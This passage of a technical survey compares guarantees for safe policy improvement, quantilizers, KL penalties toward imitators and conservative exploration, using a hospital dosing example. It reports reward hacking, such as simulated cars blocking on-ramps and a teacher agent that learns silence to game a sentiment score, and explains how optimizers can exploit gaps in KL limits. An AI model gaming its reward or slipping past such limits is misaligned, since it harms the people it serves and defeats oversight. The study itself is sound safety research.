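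SPIBB limits this ratio only loosely. It frees an action in a state only if the baseline took that action there at least N∧ times. If the log records N visits to the state, the action was taken in at least N∧/N of them, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most about N/N∧, which is 100 in this example. If N∧ stays the same, a longer log loosens this limit, even though it makes the estimates of return more accurate.

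Prinster and colleagues instead use data on the harm to choose the limit. As a rough example, if a log holds 10,000 decisions and none caused harm, every reweighted harm is zero, so the estimated risk is only the allowance for one future worst case, about R/10,000. A user who tolerates harm on one decision in 1,000 could let R rise to about 10. If the user tolerated only the baseline's own rate of 0.00005, even R = 1 would be too high, so this log is too short to certify the baseline itself.

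### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* fixes the ratio before looking at any data on harm. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 and presented it at a workshop in 2016. A q-quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Start from a base distribution over actions, such as the choices people make.
2. Rank the actions by expected reward, and keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
3. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to the base probabilities.

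With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the mentor's choices consists of all the Bs, which are 5% of all choices, and an equal amount of A. The quantilizer therefore takes B half the time. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the mentor, so by the rule above no harm can become more than 1/q times as frequent. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that the cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is, on average, at most ten times the cost of relying on the base distribution.

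Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's results as a guarantee on total performance, the stated reward plus whatever that reward omits. If the omitted part can only be a loss, and that loss averages k under the base distribution, a quantilizer's average total is at least its average stated reward minus k/q. If an injury is as bad as losing 1,000 units of pay, k is 0.00005 × 1,000 = 0.05.

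| q | Share of B | Average pay | Harms per million | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.515 | 50 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.530 | 100 | 0.430 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.650 | 500 | 0.150 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.799 | 1,000 | −0.201 |

The best guarantee comes from q = 1, which is plain imitation. Always taking A would in fact do better, with a total of 0.5, but the quantilizer has no information about which action is harmful. If the hidden loss came from A instead, always taking A would give only 0.447.

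If an injury counted as a loss of less than about 299 units, q = 0.05 would be the best choice in the table. With only two actions, one extreme value of q or the other always gives the best guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that values in between are best when some fairly common actions do much better than the average action.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions, and that quantilizing earns the most reward for a given limit on the ratio. A seemingly similar but much less safe approach is to pick the action with the highest sum of pay and λ times the logarithm of the mentor's probability for it. The program then always takes B if λ is below about 0.10 and always takes A if λ is above that. *When to use quantilization* points out that programs maximizing such a sum tend to settle on one action, so the hidden loss can be very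 large if that action was rare in the base distribution.

Assuming that hidden effects are never good is a strong assumption. Suppose A did some unrewarded good that exactly offset the harm from B under the baseline. Then k would be zero, and the formula would appear to allow a policy of always taking B, which would cause harm without the good from A to offset it. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

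Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real goal was to stay up and move ahead. On all three tasks, the quantilizers beat programs trained to maximize the stated reward. They did clearly better than imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on recorded demonstrations, so they only approximated the behavior the theorems describe.

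### If the mentor never takes B

Now suppose the baseline always takes A. The log contains no Bs, and R is infinite for any policy that might take B, so the ratio rule gives no guarantee for such a policy.

Almost every method in the comparison now avoids B. SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of zero for B. A lower-bound method has no data on B, so it has to assume the lowest possible reward. The held-out test estimates a return of zero for a policy that always takes B and rejects it. A Seldonian test has no basis for approving that policy. A quantilizer can't choose an action outside its base distribution. B is an unprecedented event, so with high probability a sufficiently pessimistic agent never takes it.

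The protection is complete in this case, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing that B is dangerous. If B were harmless, the same protection would still apply, and the hospital would lose 0.3 units of pay on every decision for no benefit.

A mentor who rarely takes B can therefore lead to a very different result from one who never does. If the mentor took B once in 1,000 decisions, a log of 10,000 decisions would contain about ten uses, and SPIBB with N∧ = 100 would keep taking B at that rate. With a log of a million decisions, SPIBB would always take B, and harm would become 1,000 times as frequent.

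### If harm takes five Bs in a row

Suppose instead that the mentor takes B 5% of the time, as before, but a single B is harmless. Only the fifth B in a row does harm, and it gives a reward of 0.01. The count then restarts.

The baseline produces such a run about once in 3.4 million decisions, so the chance that the log contains one is about 0.3%. A program that always takes B does harm on every fifth decision, about 670,000 times as often as the baseline does. The ratio rule appeared to limit this factor to 20, but it fails because the chance of harm now depends on the previous four choices, which the state description leaves out.

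The theorems for SPIBB and the lower-bound methods don't apply either, because they rely on the Markov assumption. The new policy would still earn 0.642 on average, more than the baseline, but only by luck. If every action gave a reward of 0.01 after the first injury, the new policy would earn almost nothing from the fifth decision on, no matter how small the user had set δ.

Adding the count to the state solves much of the problem, but someone has to know that the count matters. SPIBB with N∧ = 100 then has enough data to take B freely after an A, but not after another B, where it copies the baseline. The resulting policy mostly alternates between the two actions and earns about 0.65. It does harm about once in 330,000 decisions, which is ten times the baseline's rate but far better than once in five.

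Importance weights don't require the Markov assumption, an advantage that Laroche and colleagues acknowledge when they compare them with SPIBB. Suppose the log consists of separate episodes of five decisions each, and the count starts again with each episode. Under a policy of always taking B, an all-B episode has a weight of 20^5, or 3.2 million, and every other episode has a weight of zero. The log almost certainly contains no all-B episodes, so the estimated return is zero and the test rejects the policy. But if the hospital treats each decision as a separate episode, the test accepts the policy as before.

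Cohen and Hutter's events can depend on the whole history, so "this is the fifth B in a row" qualifies even if nobody recorded the count. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to complete such a run. But it may choose B four times and then ask for help, and the mentor, who ignores the count, then has a 1 in 20 chance of completing the run. When acting alone, the mentor caused harm so rarely only because the mentor almost never chose B four times in a row.

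Quantilizing each decision separately also works badly here. With q = 0.1, the chance that the next five decisions are all B rises from 0.05^5 to 0.5^5, a factor of 100,000. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the idea to sequences by choosing a whole policy and treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward at each step. Its algorithm finds such a policy in polynomial time. Because the method assumes a finite MDP, the state would still have to include the count.

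### The guarantees side by side

In the table below, "start" means the point from which a guarantee measures reward or harm.

| Guarantee | Compared with | Quantity | Start | Main assumptions | When evidence is thin | Failures it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out return test (Thomas and colleagues) | A figure the user sets, often the baseline's return | Average return | Start of an episode | Unchanged environment, known action probabilities | Returns no policy | More of any harm that the reward barely registers |
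| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | Baseline | Average return, less a slack | Fixed initial state | Finite MDP, known baseline | Copies the baseline for that action | The same, plus the baseline's rare mistakes |
| Pessimistic value estimates (Jin and colleagues) | Any policy the log covers well | Average return | Start of an episode | MDP, valid penalties | Marks the action down | The same, plus a small loss against the baseline |
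| Seldonian harm test (Thomas and colleagues) | A limit the user sets | Average of each listed harm | Start of an episode | Recorded harms, unchanged environment | Returns no solution | Harm within the limit, and any harm not on the list |
| Quantilizer (Taylor) | Base distribution | Average hidden cost | A single decision | Known base distribution, no hidden benefits | Stays within the base distribution | Up to 1/q times the base distribution's harm |
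| Pessimistic agent, reward (Cohen and Hutter) | Mentor | Future reward, in the limit | Wherever the agent has got to | True environment and mentor among the models, rewards above zero | Asks the mentor | Any loss along the way, including a trap |
| Pessimistic agent, events (Cohen and Hutter) | What has already happened | First occurrence of an event | Start of the agent's life | True environment among the models, event easy enough to check | Avoids the event or asks | Repeats of anything the mentor has caused |
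| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Mentor | Total reward | Same state for both | Learnable mentor policy, similar situations call for similar actions | Asks the mentor | The mentor's own rate of harm, and large losses before the bound takes effect |
| Online imitation (Cohen and colleagues) | Demonstrator acting alone | Probability of an event | Same start for both | Demonstrator among the models, environment treats both alike | Asks the demonstrator | Accidents the demonstrator would cause, possibly more often |

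## When the reward is wrong or the baseline is only an imitation

Every guarantee on return uses the reward the system receives. In the example of actions A and B, the pay left out most of the harm from an injury, so a program could satisfy all of these guarantees while causing 20 times as many injuries. Most real rewards are *proxies*, quantities that designers can measure and that usually correlate with what they want. A program that optimizes a proxy hard enough may find ways to raise it that make things worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

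### A bound on the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy for commute time. A program that learned to maximize average speed used its cars to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

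The correlation was real, but it held only for ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a good proxy relative to a baseline. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, across the states and actions that the baseline visits. For any such proxy they prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) × [ G_proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

G_true and G_proxy are the new policy's gains over the baseline in average true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of visits to state-action pairs.

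The bound works because an r-correlated proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. Moving away from the baseline can raise the uncorrelated part only by a limited amount, which depends on χ², so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, so the term after the minus sign is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.17. If the proxy rises by only 0.7, the true reward may fall by 0.17.

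The theorem requires the new policy to visit only state-action pairs that the baseline also visits. It also requires r to be positive, and nobody can measure r without knowing the true reward. With only two actions, like A and B, average pay and average true value are always perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. If an injury is as bad as losing fewer than 299 units of pay, r is 1 and always taking B is better. If an injury is worse than that, r is −1 and the theorem doesn't apply. The hospital probably couldn't tell from its log which case holds, because the log more likely than not contains no injury.

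Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this idea in five simulated settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

| Setting | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
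| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did far worse than the baseline in every setting. The insulin results show why a penalty on actions may not help. The proxy included the cost of insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline's actions while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits penalizes this drift because the glucose level is part of the state. For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each answer is a single decision. The advantage of χ² over KL was small there.

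The researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a hospital couldn't do, so these results show each penalty at its best.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize the worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a sharper bound:

G_true ≥ r × G_proxy − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − G_proxy² )

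In the example where the proxy rises by 0.9, the sharper bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.17 to 0.19. But both bounds cross zero when G_proxy equals √((1 − r²)χ²), so the sharper bound doesn't guarantee improvement in any case where the older one doesn't. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than with the earlier method, but they know of no principled way to choose r.

They also found that, in practice, policies from the earlier method still visited some state-action pairs that the baseline never reached, which the theorem rules out. The method uses a neural network to estimate the ratio of visits, and its original version trained that network too little. More training greatly reduced the forbidden visits.

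### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Offline learners sometimes do well even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 logs of simulated walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks.

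One of the robots, the hopper, has to move forward quickly without falling. On several of its logs, ATAC, the method based on relative pessimism, often did much better when trained on wrong rewards than the policy that had produced the log. In some cases it did better than when it was trained on the true reward. It also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

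Li and colleagues explain this with a grid world that contains a key and some lava. Episodes that touch the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recorded episode, so it prefers paths where the data continue. These paths lead to the key whatever the reward labels are. They call this preference for staying within the data a *survival instinct*.

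Their theorem requires the algorithm to be pessimistic enough and the log to cover the best policy. The log must also have a *positive data bias*: any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible by the wrong reward must also be nearly optimal by the true one. The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and nobody can check it without the true reward. Still, it identifies which logs should work, and the experiments mostly agree:

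- In most hopper logs, longer episodes have higher true returns because a fall ends the episode. The two algorithms with proven pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards on the logs where this pattern was strong.
- In the logs of another robot, the half-cheetah, every episode has 1,000 steps, so length carries no information. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than copying the log.
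- Logs that mixed many behavior policies offered many ways to stay within the data, both good and bad. There, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the true reward.

The last result goes against the usual advice to collect varied data. Varied data helps when the reward is right, but it also gives a learner with a wrong reward more ways to make bad choices.

The way the researchers prepared the data limits how far the experiments apply to hospitals. Before training the hopper and a similar walking robot on wrong rewards, they deleted the transitions that ended an episode. A fall then led outside the data, where the learner assumed the worst possible outcome. The diuretic log includes deaths, so training on the negated reward would not discourage the learner from choosing actions that lead to death.

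Li and colleagues also prove that the learned policy will rarely leave safe states if the log covers only safe states and some safe policy stays within it. They suggest deleting unsafe records to achieve this. On a safety benchmark, ordinary offline learners trained on logs filtered this way did about as well as specialized methods, except on one group of tasks. Filtering works when an action is reliably dangerous, because it removes every record of that action. But it would make action B, which injures one patient in a thousand, look perfectly safe, because it would delete the injuries and keep the harmless uses.

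### When a KL penalty fails

Training on human feedback usually relies on a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They show that the penalty can fail if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the original model has an error above t is 1/t³, for t above 1. One answer in a trillion then has an error above 10,000, and these errors average 15,000. A new policy could give one of these answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave like the original model. Its average proxy reward would rise by 15, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.02 nats (a *nat* is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). The true reward would hardly change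 unless the rare answers were extremely good or bad. By using even rarer answers with larger errors, a policy could raise the proxy reward without limit while its divergence shrank to zero.

The chi-squared divergence of the policy in this example is about a million, so a chi-squared penalty would very likely rule it out.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They show why independence matters with an example in which middling answers get noisy scores while very good and very bad ones get accurate scores. Noise can raise only the middling answers' scores, so the highest scores go to them.

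They then examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence from the baseline. Giving the best text it found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. A later study, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), also notes that common open reward models tend to look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and it created heavy tails artificially to test a remedy. Heavy tails therefore seem to be a possible cause of reward hacking, but not the usual one today.

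Limiting the size of the reward removes this particular problem. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does this by setting the reward for an answer to the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference answer. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can itself make the reward wrong. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would get the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

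### Why closeness to an imitation isn't enough

So far, we have assumed access to the exact trusted policy. Developers who want a language model to resemble certain people don't have those people's policy, only a model that has learned to predict what those people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show how using this predictive model as the baseline can make a KL penalty ineffective.

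Suppose a mentor never takes action B, while an imitator of that mentor takes it with probability 0.005. A new policy simply copies the imitator. Then

KL(mentor ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 and KL(new ‖ imitator) = 0,

but KL(new ‖ mentor) = ∞

because the new policy sometimes does what the mentor never does. Training an imitator makes the first number small, and the penalty keeps the second one small. Safety depends on the third, which neither of them controls.

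More data can help with this if the imitator treats each decision as a toss of the same biased coin. After 10,000 As, such an imitator gives B a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the penalty for taking B ten times in a row would be 77 nats.

An ideal imitator also gives weight to hypotheses such as "A for the first 10,000 decisions, then always B". This hypothesis fits the record exactly as well as "always A", so the record can't reduce its relative weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight. An optimizer that takes B from then on would incur a total penalty of about 14 nats, whether it took B ten times or ten million times.

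The safety of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent depends on hypotheses of the same form. When the baseline is only an imitation, these hypotheses are a weakness, because an imitator can't rule out that the person would behave differently after an unprecedented event, and an optimizer can exploit that uncertainty.

Theorem 1 generalizes the example. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and ξ(h) for the probability that an ideal predictor gave to the history so far. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time, and v is any value below the best achievable according to that predictor. The proof shows that some policy has a value above v and a total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, of less than

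K(E) + K(reward function) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits

where d is a constant. The choice of v is free, so it can make the third term short, perhaps at some cost in value. If the sum were 200 bits, the divergence would be at most 139 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is about 0.00014 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation.

An optimizer with that allowance could copy the imitator until something new happened and then pursue reward almost freely. There will always be simple events that haven't happened yet, such as reaching a certain step for the first time, because some enormous step numbers have very short descriptions. More training data therefore helps only extremely slowly.

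The theorem describes the reward a policy can obtain but doesn't show that obtaining it causes harm. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward. Their ideal predictor also considers every computable hypothesis, and nobody can compute that predictor exactly.

### The teacher that stopped talking

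The experiment in the same paper tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student in a written conversation. The agent played the teacher and earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Another copy of Mixtral served as the imitator, and the agent's design limited its divergence from that copy to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

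The agent with an allowance of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns, and staying silent used very little once the pattern was established. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The agent with 10 nats used almost all its allowance moving toward silence, but only partly succeeded.

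GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. A limit of 10 nats allows the agent to always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent was much further from the people in the training data than from the imitator.

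When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit, silence was at least as common as before, and with a limit of 20 nats it was more common. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the divergence per *token*, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

The evidence comes from six successful training runs with one model. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not why it was simple. They confirmed that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple behavior, but not that pursuing near-maximal reward is generally simple.

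### An imitator that asks when unsure

To fix this, they use the online imitation agent of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the policy to stay close to. If one of that agent's leading models gives B a probability of zero and another gives it 0.005, the agent never takes B itself and asks for help 0.5% of the time.

While the true mentor is among its leading models, this imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so the divergence from the imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the mentor. A limit on the first is therefore also a limit on the second. The drawback is that there may be no policy close enough to the imitator, in which case the agent has to ask. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the idea because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but are reluctant to endorse this where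 a catastrophe is possible.

Even if KL divergence from the mentor is measured exactly, limiting it protects mainly against things the mentor would never do. With a total limit of 10 nats, an optimizer could raise the probability of an accident from one in a million to about 76%. Guarding against rare accidents would require a much smaller limit.

### How far the argument reaches current language models

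In 2025, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. Recent papers describe more varied practice. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on human feedback typically includes such a penalty, often toward a model already trained on example answers. That model is still an imitation, so the argument applies to it too.

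Much current training instead uses *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) says a KL penalty is common there too, but *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty to zero, as other recent work does. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point, so the quality of the imitation hardly matters. These are research setups, and leading companies may train their models differently.

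Other work questions whether distance from the original model is the right thing to limit. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), removing the KL penalty did serious damage when the reward model was an ordinary one, but with a deliberately pessimistic reward model, the language model moved far from the original and still produced good answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training toward regions where the reward model tends to be more accurate works better than a KL penalty. Both papers measure the general quality of answers, and such measurements could miss a rare harm.

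Theorem 1 gives a reason not to rely on a KL penalty as the main protection against a very capable optimizer, particularly one that will meet new situations. But it doesn't show that today's models have the kind of hidden alternatives that an ideal predictor would have.

### Consulting the person directly

An agent with a mentor avoids the problem of imitation because the real person makes the decision. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognize every dangerous one. Their agent is also free to maximize reward whenever it isn't deferring, whereas an agent with a KL limit must always stay near the mentor's usual behavior.

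This freedom makes the mentor's own lapses matter more. Suppose the mentor takes B once in 1,000 decisions, or about 10 times in 10,000. After the first time, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer protects against B, and an agent that follows the reward could take B on every decision. Limiting the agent's total KL divergence from the real mentor to 10 nats would keep the average number of Bs in 10,000 decisions to at most about 27. An agent could guarantee that limit only with an imitator that never overestimates what the mentor might do, and nobody has built one for a language model.

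## Repeated updates and changing conditions

A hospital that adopts a new dosing rule will keep collecting records and may want to revise the rule again a year later. Most of the theorems so far cover only one revision, in an environment that stays the same.

### How losses and failures add up

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, each update has a slack ζ of 0.02 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, and each new policy becomes the baseline for the next.

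| Updates | Total loss permitted | Chance that every guarantee holds | δ per update for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | everything | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

If the return is the survival rate, twenty updates could lower it from 93.8% to 53.8% without violating any of the twenty guarantees. Every update would have to lower the rate by the full amount its guarantee allows, which is unlikely with a method that usually finds improvements.

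The third column assumes that failures are independent. In the correction to the 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement, Thomas leaves open whether this calculation is valid for the incremental method, because that method's tests all rely on shared training data. The last column uses the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities and holds whether or not the failures are independent.

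Raising the confidence level takes relatively little extra data. With a Hoeffding bound, the data needed for a given slack ζ grow in proportion to ln(1/δ), so lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 doubles the data needed for each update. Reducing the slack takes far more, because the data needed grow with 1/ζ². Keeping the total loss over twenty updates to 0.02 means allowing each update to lose only 0.001, which takes 400 times as much data per update as allowing each to lose 0.02. A hospital that wanted both the higher confidence and the smaller slack would need 800 times the data for every update.

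### Fixed and moving baselines

Slack doesn't accumulate if every new policy has to do at least as well as the original one, as in Thomas and colleagues' experiments with the incremental method. The program keeps a list of policies that have passed the held-out test, runs the one with the best predicted return, and uses the new records to look for another. On Mountain Car, with 200 trajectories and an approximate bound, it reached between 0.7 and 0.86 on a normalized scale, compared with about 0.6 for a single update from the same number of trajectories. Better policies produce records of better behavior, which make it easier to certify further improvements.

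The version they ran also keeps its old test data, even though those data influenced which policies produced the later records. Their safety analysis covers only a version that discards the test data after each accepted policy. They judged that the bias was small and that the extra data justified it.

A fixed baseline doesn't protect the gains from earlier updates. If ten updates raise survival from 93.8% to 96%, an eleventh could lower it back to 93.8% and still satisfy its guarantee. A moving baseline would limit that loss to ζ, but it would allow the slow decline in the table. A hospital could test each candidate against both the original policy and the current one, dividing δ between the two tests.

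### A budget for exploration

Some programs learn by trying new policies on the job, and their early attempts may be poor. Conservative exploration limits the total cost. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that after every episode k, with high probability,

J(π₁) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × J(baseline)

where π₁ to π_k are the policies used so far and α is the fraction of the baseline's return that the user is willing to lose.

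The program builds up a budget for experiments by following the baseline, since each baseline episode earns J(baseline) and the condition requires only a fraction 1 − α of that. Before each episode, the program pessimistically estimates what it has earned so far plus what a promising new policy would add. If the total satisfies the condition, it runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

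Suppose survival under the baseline is 93.8% and α is 0.01. After 10,000 patients on the baseline, the budget is a loss of 93.8 survivors. A policy that might kill every patient could then be tried on 101 people, and the condition would still hold if they all died, although about 95 of them would have survived under the baseline. The permitted loss also keeps growing as long as the program runs.

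Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inventory problem, in which a manager orders stock for a store that holds six items. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best possible average was 0.603. Over 100 runs, the conservative program always met the condition, while an ordinary learning program often violated it during the first 15,000 steps. The conservative program took longer to learn, especially when α was small, but both programs' total regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

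The theorem for continuous operation assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out irreparable mistakes. Garcelon and colleagues still warn that switching back to the baseline may not restore its usual performance, because an experiment can leave the program in a state that the baseline would never have reached and handles badly.

Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, check the budget by reweighting past trajectories, so their method needs no model of the environment and can handle continuous states. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the condition holds at every episode. The logarithm in their bound matches a schedule that gives episode k a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²), where π is the number 3.14…. These probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many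 episodes. A hospital could use the same schedule without knowing in advance how many updates it will make. With δ = 0.05, the twentieth update would have a failure probability of 0.000076 and need about three times as much data as a single update at 0.05.

A budget for total loss over many episodes can still allow a large loss in any one of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require the policy in every episode to have an expected return within κ of the baseline's. Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline with a more exploratory policy, and uses only as much of the exploratory policy as a pessimistic estimate of the return allows. With probability 1 − δ, the policy meets this requirement in every episode.

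The stricter condition adds a fixed amount of order H³SAΔ/κ² to the total regret. Here H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Δ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. For ten-day stays with 60 states, two actions, Δ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the added regret is about 12 million, the same as from following the baseline for 12 million stays. With a cumulative budget, it is about 1.1 million. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

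### Many small updates: Deep SPI

Programs that learn complex tasks may update their policies thousands of times, often using a learned model of the environment. The model can be badly wrong about situations that the current policy rarely reaches. For example, it might predict a reward of 20 in situations where the true rewards are negative, and a large update could then lead the program into them.

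*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) keeps each new policy in a *neighborhood* of the current one. An update may multiply the probability of any action by a factor from 2 − C to C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. The paper's first theorem assumes a finite problem and exact values for how much better or worse each action is than the current policy. If every update moves to the best policy in the neighborhood, the return never falls and eventually reaches the highest possible value.

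But small steps don't limit the total change. In the example of actions A and B, the policy with the highest return always takes B, the harmful action. With C = 1.01, the program could go from taking B 5% of the time to taking it 50% of the time in about 230 updates. Harm would then be ten times as frequent, even though the return had risen at every step. To limit the harm, someone would have to compare each new policy with the original one as well as with the previous one.

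The theorem about learned models has the familiar form of an improvement guarantee with slack:

true gain ≥ gain predicted by the model − ζ

ζ = N × ℓ × [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ]

where N is the average episode length, D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability, and ℓ combines the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states. The program measures these errors under the current policy, and the restriction on D makes them informative about the new one.

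The slack can be large. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005 and episodes of 1,000 steps, ζ is about 299,000 times ℓ. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted return is at most 100, and keeping ζ below 1% of that maximum would require ℓ to be below about 0.0000033. Each update also has its own ζ, so the slack accumulates as before.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a method that removes the incentive to move action probabilities outside a set range. DeepSPI applies the same limit to changes that come from improving the model. Delgrange and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games, with extra randomness such as a 30% chance of repeating the previous action. It had better aggregate scores than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a similar model without that limit. It also predicted next states more accurately than DeepMDP.

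These scores show that the restriction doesn't prevent good performance, but they don't measure how often an update made the policy worse. The theorem also requires D to be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, that allows an increase of about 1%, while PPO users commonly allow 10% or 20%, so the theorem probably doesn't cover the Atari results. A variant that trained its policy only on games simulated by the model learned something in several of them, but its median score was below PPO's.

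*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) guarantees that expected costs stay within limits the user specifies, rather than guaranteeing the return. It calculates how many episodes are enough for an update to a safe policy to produce another safe policy with any chosen probability. The same analysis covers slightly unsafe policies, so later updates can restore safety after a failed one.

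### When last year's log is out of date

Suppose survival under the current rule has held steady at 94%. Under a candidate rule, survival would have fallen steadily from 97% to 93% over the past year, because the drug it relies on is losing its effect. The candidate's average for the year is 95%, so it would pass a held-out test on a large enough log, even though it is already worse than the current rule. If the trend continues, survival under the candidate will be 91% in six months. A larger log from the same year would only make the hospital more confident in the outdated average.

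Changing conditions also affect the choice of baseline. If patients arrive sicker than they used to, a required return based on old records may be impossible to reach. If they arrive healthier, a policy worse than the current one may still meet the requirement.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, instead compare forecasts of how both policies will perform in a future episode:

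1. Use importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have done in every past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each series of estimates, and extend it to the future episode.
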